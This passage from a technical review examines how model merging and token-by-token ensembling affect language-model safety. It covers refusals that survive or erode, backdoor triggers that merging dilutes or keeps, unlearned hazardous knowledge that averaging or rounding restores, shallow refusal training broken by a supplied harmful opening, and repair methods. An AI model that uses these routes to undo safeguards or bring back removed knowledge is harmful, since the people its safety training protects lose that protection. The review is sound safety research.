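Some triggers hardly depend on the affected parent. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one affected image classifier with nine clean ones trained on the same task. A trigger that only the affected parent had learned worked in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. A second kind of trigger, which exploited a weakness already present in the shared starting model, worked in 27% of cases on one dataset and 84% on another. It also worked in merges of only clean models. Adding clean parents does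 not dilute such a weakness, because each of them brings another copy of it. The same is true of Gemma's weakness to reworded requests.

Dilution can also fail when the affected parents make up a larger share of the merge. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six image classifiers, two of them affected. Even with the most accurate merging method they tried, triggers worked more than 70% of the time on the two affected tasks. The triggers also worked more often on some tasks whose parents were clean, perhaps because the planted change lay in weights that all the tasks use. Each parent had learned a different task, so no clean parent had been trained on either affected task. Some merging methods also add more than a sixth of each task vector, which would leave the triggers stronger than plain averaging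 does.

Most of these tests used classifiers. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research on planting triggers in merged models also focused on classification or fixed outputs, and that triggers for undoing a chat model's safety training remain largely unexplored. Testing each parent separately would also miss a planted behaviour that appears only after several parents are merged. The paper traces this kind of attack to earlier work.

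### Removed knowledge

Developers sometimes use *unlearning* to train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If only one parent was trained this way, only its task vector contains the removal, and the starting model and the other parents still have the knowledge. Averaging should then bring the knowledge back.

The arithmetic is similar to that for the safety specialist. Suppose the starting model has a margin of +3 for the correct answer to a hazardous question, so it answers correctly 95% of the time. Unlearning subtracts 6 from the margin, which lowers accuracy to 5%. Averaging the unlearned model with one ordinary parent halves the subtraction, so the merged model is right 50% of the time. With four ordinary parents, it is right 86% of the time, only 9 percentage points less than the starting model.

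Direct tests of such merges seem scarce. The closest evidence is in *Representational Inertia* (2026), which describes swapping single layers between an original model and a version that had unlearned hazardous biology. Putting one original layer back into the unlearned model raised its accuracy to 63%, 62% or 47%, depending on the layer. Inserting one unlearned layer into the original model left its accuracy at 64% to 66%. It took three unlearned layers together to lower accuracy to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

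This experiment is close to a real merge, because some merging methods build a model from whole layers of different parents. It suggests that knowledge is easier to restore than to remove, though the original layer might have supplied the restored knowledge. But *Representational Inertia* also reports that part of the lost accuracy came back when one direction, computed without using the original model, was removed from the unlearned model's activations. At least some of the knowledge was therefore still in the unlearned model, and how much depended on the unlearning method.

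A model can regain unlearned knowledge even if nobody adds back any of the original model's weights. Developers often round a model's weights to a few bits each to save memory. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that models trained to unlearn a set of news articles retained about 13% of the original model's knowledge of them, but about 54% after rounding to four bits. The paper argues that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow region where the model fails to recall the articles, and that rounding pushes them out of it. Averaging an unlearned model with an ordinary parent also changes its weights, moving them toward those of a model that never lost the knowledge.

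If all the parents are fine-tuned from a model that has already unlearned the material, the removal is part of θ₀, and averaging alone would not dilute it. But the fine-tuning could still undo it. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model that had unlearned news articles recovered its knowledge of them after fine-tuning on a general dataset of instructions and responses that was unlikely to contain them. A task vector from similar training might have the same effect in a merge.

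He et al. found that merged models kept more of the starting model's general knowledge when the merging coefficients were small or when the method discarded many entries of each task vector, although DARE, which discards entries at random, worked less well. They counted this retention as an advantage, but it is a disadvantage if the starting model has hazardous knowledge that one of the task vectors is supposed to remove.

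Unlearning survives merging better when every parent has unlearned the same material. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes a TIES merge of two unlearned models, one of which had forgotten less than the other. The test measured how well an outsider could tell from the model's behaviour whether a given text had been in its training data. Keeping 80% of the entries in each task vector worked best. Keeping all of them did worse, possibly because it let in the influence of the parent that had forgotten less.

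Merging can also make it easier to remove a dataset's influence from a model. If each parent learned from its own dataset, a developer can leave out one parent and merge the rest again. The new model then contains nothing from the omitted dataset, provided that dataset did not influence the other parents or the choice of merging coefficients. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) develops merging for this purpose.

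### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word. *ParaPO* (2025) summarises earlier findings that larger models do this more and that models memorise frequently repeated passages more readily. The dangers it lists are leaks of personal data, copyright violations, and inflated scores on tests that a model has already seen.

The effect of merging on memorised text should depend on when the parents learned it. A passage that the starting model memorised is in every parent, so there is no particular reason to expect averaging to remove it. A passage from one parent's fine-tuning data is in only one task vector, so averaging may weaken it. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) proposes fusing models' weights to make memorisation more selective.

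Exact recall of a long passage is especially easy to disrupt because the model has to get every token right. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% completes a 50-token passage 61% of the time. Halving the log-odds of each correct token lowers its probability only to about 91%, but the chance of completing the passage falls below 1%. For a ten-token string, such as a phone number, the same change lowers the chance from 90% to 38%. A merged model could therefore reproduce very few long copyrighted passages in a test and still leak private details.

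To detect a reduction in recitation, a test also needs a starting model that recites something. The text-matching check that Ma and colleagues ran on copyright requests flagged no responses from either the starting models or their mathematics merges, so it could not have detected a reduction. Low recall on any such test is far weaker than differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one training example can affect a model.

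### How the properties compare

Suppose a developer averages five parent models: a safety specialist, a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, a model with a hidden trigger, and two ordinary specialists. The merge keeps a fifth of each task vector. The trigger will probably stop working, but the merged model will also refuse less often than the safety specialist and know more hazardous biology than the unlearned parent. Adding more ordinary parents would weaken the trigger further and make the other two problems worse, but a developer who tested only for triggers would see steady improvement.

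The table applies to plain averaging of parents that share a starting model. Larger coefficients or methods such as TIES can preserve more of what a single parent learned, whether or not it is wanted.

| Property | What a test measures | Where it is stored | Likely effect of averaging | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal inherited from the starting model | Compliance with plain harmful requests | All parents | Mostly keeps it, with some erosion | Experiments on language models |
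| Refusal learned by one specialist | Compliance with plain harmful requests | One parent | Dilutes it | Experiments on language models |
| Weakness to disguised requests | Compliance under attack | All parents, if the starting model has it | Keeps it | One study with small samples |
| Trigger that one parent learned | How often the trigger produces the planted response | One parent | Dilutes it, more so with more clean parents | Experiments on text and image models |
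| Trigger that exploits the starting model | How often the trigger produces the planted response | All parents | Keeps much of it | Experiments on image models |
| Hazardous knowledge that no parent has unlearned | Accuracy on hazardous questions | All parents | Keeps it, as in the merges of chat models with their untuned originals | Experiments on two pairs of language models |
| Hazardous knowledge that one parent has unlearned | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Removal in one parent, knowledge in the others | Restores it | Inference from layer swaps, rounding and fine-tuning |
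| Text memorised by the starting model | Word-for-word recall | All parents | Keeps it | Inference |
| Text memorised in one parent's fine-tuning | Word-for-word recall | One parent | Dilutes it, long passages most | Inference |

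## Merging methods designed to keep safety

Plain averaging weakens refusals that only one parent learned, and adding several task vectors at full strength can weaken even refusals that all the parents inherited. Hammoud and colleagues tried to avoid such losses by tuning the merging coefficients on example refusals. Most later methods are designed to find the part of the weights that matters for safety, then protect or repair it.

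A low attack success rate does not by itself show that a merging method preserves safety. The method's designers may have tuned its settings on the same test, or the merged model may also refuse harmless requests. Some methods also add new safety training, which can hide the loss of the parent models' original safety.

### Repairing selected layers

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) start with a chat model that LoRA fine-tuning on an ordinary task has made less safe. They also train a safety specialist from the same chat model, on up to 2,500 harmful prompts with safe responses. They then check each layer of the fine-tuned model and merge in the specialist only where the layer seems to have drifted from safe behaviour.

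To find those layers, they subtract the untuned model's weights from the chat model's. The difference V records what alignment training changed in that layer. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the same layer, its score is

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.

Multiplying by C stretches the part of ΔW that lies along the directions alignment training changed most, and shrinks the rest. A score near 1 means ΔW lay mostly along those directions. If the score is below a threshold, the method replaces ΔW with a weighted average of ΔW and the specialist's change to that layer. The best threshold was 0.65 on Qwen-2, 0.7 on Llama-2 and 0.75 on Llama-3.1, and the method altered about 30 LoRA layers in each model.

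The table shows results for models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Harmful responses are those that Llama Guard 3 flagged on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful, original chat model | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, SafeMERGE | Mathematics, fine-tuned | Mathematics, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
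| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Three of the four models ended up safer than the original chat model, so the specialist must have added refusals beyond those the chat model already made. Mixing safety examples into the mathematics training data, without any merging, lowered the harmful rates to 7.5%, 12.5%, 13.7% and 12.5%, so some of the benefit comes from the safety data itself.

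The choice of layers still matters. When Djuhera and colleagues chose Llama-3.1's layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by cosine similarity, harmful responses fell only to 17.4% and mathematics accuracy dropped to 42.1%.

But the cosine test misses updates that oppose the safety direction, because reversing the sign of an update never changes its score. Suppose a layer has two weights and alignment training changed only the first, so V = (1, 0) and multiplying by C sets the second entry of any update to zero. An update of (4, 3) becomes (4, 0) and scores 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.7. An update of (−4, 3) becomes (−4, 0) and also scores 0.8, although it pushes the first weight in the opposite direction to alignment training. Djuhera and colleagues describe the test as catching updates that are perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, but the formula catches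 only the perpendicular ones.

The main results also don't establish how well the repair generalises, because the sweep that picked 0.65 as Qwen-2's best threshold used the same mathematics and DirectHarm tests as the table. Improvements were similar on HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests, and a second classifier gave the same trends. Neither DirectHarm nor HEx-PHI contains harmless requests, so these tests can't detect a model that refuses too much.

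### Adding alignment, or going back to it

A simpler approach treats alignment as one more skill to add. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces MergeAlign, which needs an untuned model θ₀, a subject specialist made from it, and a general chat model also made from it. The method adds both task vectors to the untuned model at full strength:

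θ(merged) = θ₀ + τ(subject) + τ(alignment)

This avoids diluting the alignment update, but the subject update may still erode refusals. It apparently did not erode them when the specialists were medicine and finance models made from Llama-3-8B. The merged models were about as safe as the chat model on two sets of harmful prompts and lost little of their subject skill. Slerp, which interpolates between the two full models along a curve, gave safety scores about 10% lower. Training the specialists to prefer safe responses made the medical one about 15% safer but did not help the finance one. That training used LoRA, and full training might have done better.

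When MergeAlign was used to add Qwen2.5's alignment vector to a coding specialist, the model became safer with little loss of skill, but a mathematics specialist became both less safe and worse at mathematics. The paper suggests that reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. That might explain the lost skill, but the lost safety suggests that the two updates interfered with each other more generally. The method also needs a well-aligned chat model to copy from. The one in the medicine and finance tests had nearly perfect safety scores, so those tests provide little evidence about how the method works with less safe ones.

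If a chat model has lost safety through fine-tuning, its developer still has the safe earlier version and can average the two models' weights. Many of the models that Farn and colleagues merged this way had low attack success rates. Tuning on the safety tests cannot explain this, because they chose how much of each model to use by performance on the new task, without looking at safety. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, helped only slightly.

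One explanation is that the logistic curve is steep. If fine-tuning has lowered the margin between refusing and complying, averaging may restore most of the refusals by recovering only part of that margin.

Merging back preserves safety in a stricter sense than SafeMERGE, because it adds no new safety data. It also brings back any biases or unsafe behaviour the predecessor had. Farn and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests, not disguised ones. They found no consistent relation between model size and the safety lost in fine-tuning. Smaller Qwen models lost more than larger ones, while the reverse was true for Gemma.

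Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with a version of merging back, which had mixed results. For Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on mathematics, merging back cut harmful responses from 28.3% to 13.5% and lowered accuracy by only about one point. For Qwen-2.5, harmful responses fell only from 22.1% to 17.7%, and accuracy dropped from 77.0% to 65.7%. Merging back returns part of every layer to its earlier state, so it undoes useful changes along with harmful ones.

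### Projecting out the damage

SubSafe-Merge tries to remove only the harmful part of a task vector. Ma and colleagues begin with a public copy of the chat model whose weights someone has edited to remove its refusals. Subtracting the edited weights from the original ones shows what the edit took away. For each layer, they compute the few directions that account for most of this difference, usually eight, and call their span the *safety subspace*. They then subtract from each task vector the part that lies in this subspace:

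θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ − Pτ)

where P is the projection onto the subspace. None of this needs harmful prompts or further training.

To check that the subspace mattered for safety, they removed its strongest direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 80% to 79%. They then merged several kinds of parent into chat models at a coefficient of 0.6, with and without the projection. In the table, the third column gives the share of the task vector's squared length that lies in the subspace, and the last three give attack success rates on the 400 HarmBench requests.

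| Starting model | Parent merged in | Share in subspace | Starting model alone | Plain merge | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals removed by editing | 0.99 | 20% | 46% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals removed by editing | 0.99 | 17% | 31% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusals removed by editing | 0.99 | 48% | 59% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals removed by fine-tuning | 0.001 | 20% | 47% | 45% |
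| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.034 | 20% | 28% | 29% |

The first three rows show an apparent full recovery on an easy test. The projection removes about 99% of the task vector, so the result is almost the starting model. Qwen's mathematics accuracy stayed at 80%, but the edited parent had added no new mathematics skill for the projection to damage. A harder test would use a parent with both a useful new skill and weakened refusals.

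The method clearly failed in the fourth row. This parent complied with 63% of harmful requests by itself, and merging it in did as much damage as merging in the edited model. Yet only 0.001 of its task vector lay in the subspace, so the projection had almost nothing to remove. That share is no more than chance, since a random direction in a layer with 4,000 outputs would have an expected share of 0.002 in an eight-dimensional subspace. Ordinary mathematics and coding skills also scored about 0.001, so the score cannot distinguish a harmless skill from a loss of refusals through fine-tuning. Even among models with edited weights, the repair was complete only when the edit used the same recipe as the edit that defined the subspace.

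For the merges with edited parents, the projection also lowered the success rate of Ma and colleagues' 50-request search attack, from 54% to 36% on Qwen and from 34% to 16% on Llama. On Mistral the rate fell only from 68% to 66%, even though compliance with plain requests had returned to its original level.

SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge use nearly opposite rules. SafeMERGE flags an update when it lies outside the directions that alignment training changed, while SubSafe-Merge removes whatever lies inside the directions that a refusal-removing edit changed. Ma and colleagues report that the two methods performed about equally well in a direct comparison. However, their version of SafeMERGE deleted whole layers whose updates lay inside the safety subspace, so the comparison does not test the rule that Djuhera and colleagues proposed. This version did better than SubSafe-Merge against the search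 attack, but not against stock rewordings of the requests.

### Settling conflicts between parents

Other methods treat lost safety as a conflict between task vectors that change the same weights. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the model's error on example questions and answers for a task. A large score means that a small proportional change to the weight would affect the error a lot. For each task, the method selects the weights that score highly in both the starting model and the specialist. It then drops any weight selected for more than one task and adds each specialist's changes only at the weights that remain.

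A merge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a coding specialist had an attack success rate of 14.75% on HarmBench, compared with 21.5% and 61.25% for the two original models. It also kept most of the specialist's coding skill, solving 37.8% of the problems on one coding test, compared with the specialist's 42.7%, and scoring higher than the specialist on another.

The mathematics merges were less successful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the mathematics specialist each solved about 80% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, but their LED merge solved only 50%. The Mistral merge complied with 16% of harmful requests, compared with 55% and 46% for its parents, but it solved only 50% of the GSM8K problems, the same as its chat parent and far below the specialist's 75%. The merged model may have become safer partly by refusing or failing more often in general. We can't tell from this study, because its six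 tests included no harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

SigMerge, the method in *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, repairs an existing merge. It measures how much the specialists differ in each layer by comparing the layer's activations, the directions of the updates and the signs of individual weights. It may change up to 45% of the weights in the layer where the specialists differ least, but only 10% in a layer that ranks highest on all three measures. It then tests how far the merged model falls short of each specialist, and divides the weights it may change among the specialists in proportion to these shortfalls. If the model were 20 points short on safety and 5 on mathematics, and matched the specialists elsewhere, the safety specialist would get four fifths of these weights. SigMerge adds 0.6 times the relevant specialist's change to each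 allocated weight.

Across 21 merges, the safety shortfall averaged 16.8 points, and SigMerge recovered 56.3% of it, leaving about 7 points. The paper measures the shortfall on one part of each benchmark and the recovery on the rest. This rules out simple memorising of test questions, but both parts come from the same benchmarks, so SigMerge might work less well on other kinds of harmful request.

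*CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses training to set the merging coefficients. The researchers give the same prompt to a specialist and to a simple merge of five specialists, and treat the specialist's response as the better one. Preference optimisation then adjusts the coefficients to favour the specialist's responses. There is one coefficient for each specialist in each of 289 blocks of weights, or 1,445 in total, and the specialists' own weights stay fixed.

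For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the merged model scored 1.034 times as high on safety as the safety specialist, compared with 0.992 times for ordinary task arithmetic. Training on only the specialists' responses gave 1.026, so learning from the simple merge's mistakes improved safety only slightly, but it improved instruction following much more. The 1,000 safety prompts used in training came from a different dataset from the four safety tests, so this is better evidence of generalisation than SigMerge's. One of the tests also includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. But the improvement over task arithmetic is small, because the chat model and the simple merge were already fairly safe.

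### Merging in a commercial model

*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, used merging to build a model with 111 billion weights. Cohere trained six specialists from a single instruction-tuned model, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, answering from retrieved documents, and general long-document work. It merged them, trained six new specialists from the result, and merged again. Both merges were plain weighted averages, and Cohere found no significant benefit from more complex methods.

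Cohere put much of its effort into making the specialists compatible. It added a little data from other subjects to each specialist's training, and it left specialists out of trial merges one at a time to find any that harmed the rest. It concluded that consistency between the specialists mattered more than each one's peak performance. Merging took little compute, but Cohere tracked about 500 metrics, and testing each candidate took a lot.

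The merged model scored only 1.8% below the specialists on average. Cohere says code was preserved least well, and document retrieval and general performance best, but it gives no figure for safety in its discussion. Safety could have fallen sharply even with such a small average drop. If 5 of 100 metrics measured safety and each fell by 20%, while the other 95 fell by 0.8%, the average drop would still be about 1.8%.

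Cohere then trained the merged model further, in a stage it calls polishing. It fine-tuned the model on the best of four candidate responses to each prompt, then alternated between preference training and reinforcement learning. Cohere reports that this stage did more than any other to help the model respond safely and helpfully. On Cohere's own tests, the finished model gave safe responses 70.4% of the time, averaged over five categories of harm. It wrongly refused 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Both figures are for the polished model, so they do not show how much safety survived the merges.

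### Can safety be located in advance?

Most of these methods depend on locating the part of a model responsible for safety before the merge. To do this, SafeMERGE uses the difference between a chat model and its untuned original, SubSafe-Merge uses the effect of an edit, and LED-Merging uses gradients on chosen examples. MergeAlign assumes that a single task vector carries safety and will still work after another is added. If refusals also depend on something outside the part a method has located, a merge can damage them even when that part stays intact.

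Some evidence supports the assumption. Removing one direction from Qwen more than tripled its compliance and hardly affected its mathematics. SubSafe-Merge also cites earlier findings that the weights responsible for safety are few and largely separate from those for other skills. This evidence shows that damage in a particular place can break refusals, but not that all damage to refusals happens there, and the parent whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning is a counterexample.

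One response is to define the safety subspace using a wider range of unsafe models. Ma, Shi and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests as an alternative, but did not use one. A wider range might catch more kinds of damage, but the projection would also remove each added direction from useful skills. A more basic safeguard is to test each parent before merging it. Ma, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is more sensitive than their geometric check, and it would easily have caught the parent that complied with 63% of harmful requests.

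Merging a fine-tuned model with its safe predecessor largely avoids the objection, because it shrinks every change that fine-tuning made, wherever it is in the model. The merged model also loses some of the new skill, as in the Qwen-2.5 test. The method works only if the predecessor was safe, so it can't help when refusals come only from a specialist whose updates the merge has diluted.

CoMerge answers the objection differently. It judges the merged model's responses and learns the coefficients through training. SigMerge does this in part. It uses measured shortfalls to decide how much to restore, but still picks individual weights by the size of their changes. Cohere's further training after merging also works on behaviour and doesn't require knowing where in the model safety lies. All three depend on the prompts that their developers choose. Ordinary harmful requests would not reveal a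 hidden trigger or the return of unlearned knowledge, so these methods would have no signal for correcting either problem.

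## How mixing predictions token by token can create unsafe responses

A mixture of predictions can comply with requests that every parent refuses, because it chooses each token by a rule that no single parent follows. Three toy examples show how. Each uses two parents with equal shares, made-up probabilities, and at most three possible tokens at each step.

### Two ways to refuse

In the first toy example, a response to a harmful request can open with one of three tokens. "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals, and "Sure" begins a harmful response. Parent A nearly always opens with "I", and parent B nearly always opens with "Sorry".

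| Opening token | Parent A | Parent B | Probability mixing | Logit mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 98% | 0.01% | 49.0% | 24.9% |
| "Sorry" | 0.01% | 98% | 49.0% | 24.9% |
| "Sure" | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% | 50.1% |

Each parent complies 2% of the time, and so does the probability mixture, but the logit mixture complies half the time. With equal shares, logit mixing multiplies the parents' two probabilities for each token, takes the square root and rescales. Before rescaling, "I" and "Sorry" each get √(0.98 × 0.0001), or about 0.0099, while "Sure" gets √(0.0199 × 0.0199), or 0.0199, which is half the total. The refusal tokens score lower because each parent gives the other's refusal token almost no probability.

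The mixture complies more often when each parent gives the other's opening a lower probability. If that probability were 1%, the mixture would comply about 9% of the time, and if it were one in a million, the mixture would comply 91% of the time.

Rescaling causes the damage. The three square roots add up to only 0.04, so logit mixing multiplies each by 25 to make them total one. A system that instead gave no answer in the other 96% of cases would comply 2% of the time. Chan and colleagues also study a rule that takes the lowest probability any parent gives each option and then rescales. In this example, a system using that rule would comply 99% of the time.

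This failure can happen only when there are at least two ways to refuse. With one refusal token and one complying token, logit mixing averages the parents' margins, so the mixture can't be riskier than its riskier parent. Here both parents have a margin of 3.9 in favour of refusing, if we count the two refusal tokens together, but the mixture's margin is about zero. A merged model could fail the same way, because averaging the weights of similar parents approximates logit mixing. Parents descended from the same aligned model are at less risk, since they probably inherited the same opening phrases.

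Research on combining experts' opinions explains why probability mixing avoids this problem. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a theorem from the early 1980s about two conditions on a combining rule. The first is that if all the experts agree on every probability, the combination keeps those probabilities. The second is that the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only rules that meet both conditions. In the toy example, refusing is an event made up of two outcomes, "I" and "Sorry". Both parents give it a probability of 98%, so any weighted average must too. Under logit mixing, the result also depends on how each parent divides the 98% between the two words.

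Real models do strongly tend to open refusals with particular phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. But these phrases all begin with "I", so the two models would usually agree on the first word and differ on the second. By then a refusal has already begun, so the toy example probably overstates the danger for this pair.

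### A split vote under greedy decoding

Probability mixing was safe in the first example because the decoder sampled its tokens. But many systems average the parents' probabilities and then take the most probable token, which *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) describes as the usual approach. The second toy example shows how this can produce an unsafe response.

| Opening token | Parent A | Parent B | Average |
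|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 60% | 1% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" | 1% | 60% | 30.5% |
| "Sure" | 39% | 39% | 39% |

With greedy decoding, both parents always refuse, but the mixture always complies. The probability of refusing is split between two different refusals, as votes can be split between two similar candidates in an election. Logit mixing would also favor "Sure", giving it a probability of 72%.

These parents look safe only under greedy decoding. If they sampled their tokens, each would comply 39% of the time, and so would the probability mixture. With two parents, a greedy mixture chooses "Sure" only when its probability is above one third, and that threshold falls as the number of parents grows. Suppose ten parents each give 90% to a refusal opening of their own and 10% to "Sure". Each refusal opening then averages 9% while "Sure" averages 10%, so a greedy mixture always complies. Adding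 up the probabilities of all the refusal openings before choosing would prevent this, but the decoder would need a way to identify which tokens begin a refusal.

### An opening that only one parent can finish safely

In the third toy example, parent A answers every harmful request with "Sure, but I can't help", and parent B always opens with "Sorry" and refuses. B would comply if the response already began with "Sure,", but it never generates that opening itself, so both parents have a risk of zero. The example does not depend on greedy decoding or on a product of probabilities.

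Suppose we mix the two models' probabilities equally at each step. The mixture opens with "Sure," half the time. If we treat the rest of the response as a single step, then after "Sure,", A always continues with "but I can't help" and B always continues with harmful instructions, so the mixture chooses each half the time. Its risk of giving harmful instructions is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Like weight averaging, probability mixing can therefore produce a system that is riskier than any of its parents. More tests of the parents on ordinary prompts would not reveal the problem, because B complies only after an opening that it never writes itself. To find the problem, a developer would have to supply that opening and see how B continues.

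Real parent models would be less extreme. If A opens with "Sure," with probability a, and B complies after that opening with probability c, the mixture's risk is ac/4. If A opens this way 10% of the time and B then complies 50% of the time, the risk is 1.25%, which is much lower than 25% but still higher than the zero risk of either parent alone.

Yun and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary tasks when the parent models divide words into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "Sofia" as a single token. If the mixture writes "So" as the start of that name, the model has to continue from a fragment it would not have produced, and its next predictions can be nonsense. Alone, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B solved 72.4% and 74.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, but an existing method that mixed them at every token solved only 59.6%. The experiment measured skill rather than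 safety, but it shows that models can perform badly when they have to continue text unlike their own.

### How deep refusal training goes

The third example matters in practice only if real models resemble parent B. Qi and colleagues argue that many do. They call safety training *shallow safety alignment* when it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response.

To measure this depth, they took harmful responses and compared each chat model's next-token predictions with those of its untuned original at every position. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They also gave the chat models the beginning of a harmful response and let them continue it. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful responses rose from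 near zero to over 50%.

The reverse experiment gave untuned models the beginning of a refusal. The table shows how often their responses were still harmful.

| Supplied opening | Untuned Llama-2-7B | Untuned Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Safety training can therefore achieve a low attack success rate by changing little more than the opening words of responses. Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training might not change more. First, people who write example responses rarely begin with harmful text and then refuse. Second, reinforcement learning rewards or penalises a model's own responses, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training rarely covers what it would do after a different opening.

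*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a third reason, which is that some tokens affect training more than others. When a model learns by imitation, each update raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An untuned model may give the first word of a refusal a low probability, so the update there is large. After "I cannot fulfill your", the next word is already likely, so the update is smaller. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal at later positions vanishes as p approaches one.

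Their measurements only partly match that ideal case. On refusals of 256 harmful requests, two untuned Llama models gave the next token a probability that rose steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text. But a probability of 0.5 leaves half the training push in place, so this is a better explanation of why training favours early tokens than of why later ones would hardly change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens at later positions.

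More recent work confirms that the start of a response matters a great deal. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 720 responses from four chat models to disguised harmful requests. They used the logits for the first five tokens to compute a score that compares complying words with refusing ones. When they paired a successful attack with a failed one, the successful attack had the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), mixing in a safety-trained model's predictions for the first three steps raised refusals from 30.4% to 92.7%.

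Refusal training can also change a model's predictions beyond the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which changed the models' predictions at later positions and often made them harder to attack. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that preference optimisation mainly changed the first few tokens, while imitation with augmented training data affected tokens more evenly. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that models trained with its method for reasoning about safety diverged strongly from the starting model throughout their responses to safety prompts. A parent trained in one of these ways might refuse even after "Sure,", which would lower c in the formula above.

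The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead assesses the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies. Its divergence from the unaligned model peaks near that decision and then fades. When the decision was overwritten, replies became safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. In a mixture, another parent could influence the decision, so the weak point might move from the opening words to the decision.

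The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. Parent B is an exaggerated example of a real tendency. A developer can check how strong that tendency is in a given parent by supplying the opening words of its response.

### Letting the text so far set the weights

Per-response mixing avoids the third failure because one parent writes the whole response, so B never has to continue from "Sure,". The risk is the average of the parents' risks, which is zero. It also keeps compliance at 2% in the first example, and in the second it produces no compliant responses if each parent decodes greedily.

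A system can get the same results while choosing one token at a time. Let x be the text so far, and let p₁(x) be the probability that the first parent would have given to that text. Under per-response mixing, the probability that the next token is v is

p(v | x) = [w₁p₁(x)p₁(v | x) + w₂p₂(x)p₂(v | x) + …] / [w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …].

This is probability mixing with weights that change as the response grows. Each parent's weight is its original share times the probability it gave to the text so far, rescaled so the weights add up to one. By Bayes' rule, this weight is the probability that per-response mixing picked that parent, given the text so far.

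We can prove this by multiplying the probabilities at each step of a complete response y. Since p₁(x)p₁(v | x) is the probability that the first parent gives to x followed by v, the numerator at each step is the denominator at the next. Everything therefore cancels except the last numerator, w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + …, which is the per-response formula.

In the third example, A gave "Sure," a probability of one and B gave it zero. After that opening, A therefore has all the weight, and the response ends with "but I can't help". With fixed weights, B would still have half the influence. If B instead opened with "Sure," once in a thousand responses, its own risk would be 0.1%. Its weight after "Sure," would fall to about 0.001, so the mixture's risk would be 0.05%, exactly the parents' average. With fixed weights, the mixture would still comply 25% of the time.

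The formula comes from speech recognition. Pusateri, Van Gysel and colleagues (2019) show in *Connecting and Comparing Language Model Interpolation Techniques* that using fixed weights amounts to assuming every model gave the text so far the same probability. They tested fixed and updated weights at Apple, using simple models that predict each word from the previous three. Updated weights lowered the word error rate from 4.2% to 3.8% for requests to a smart speaker. The improvement on Wikipedia text was much smaller.

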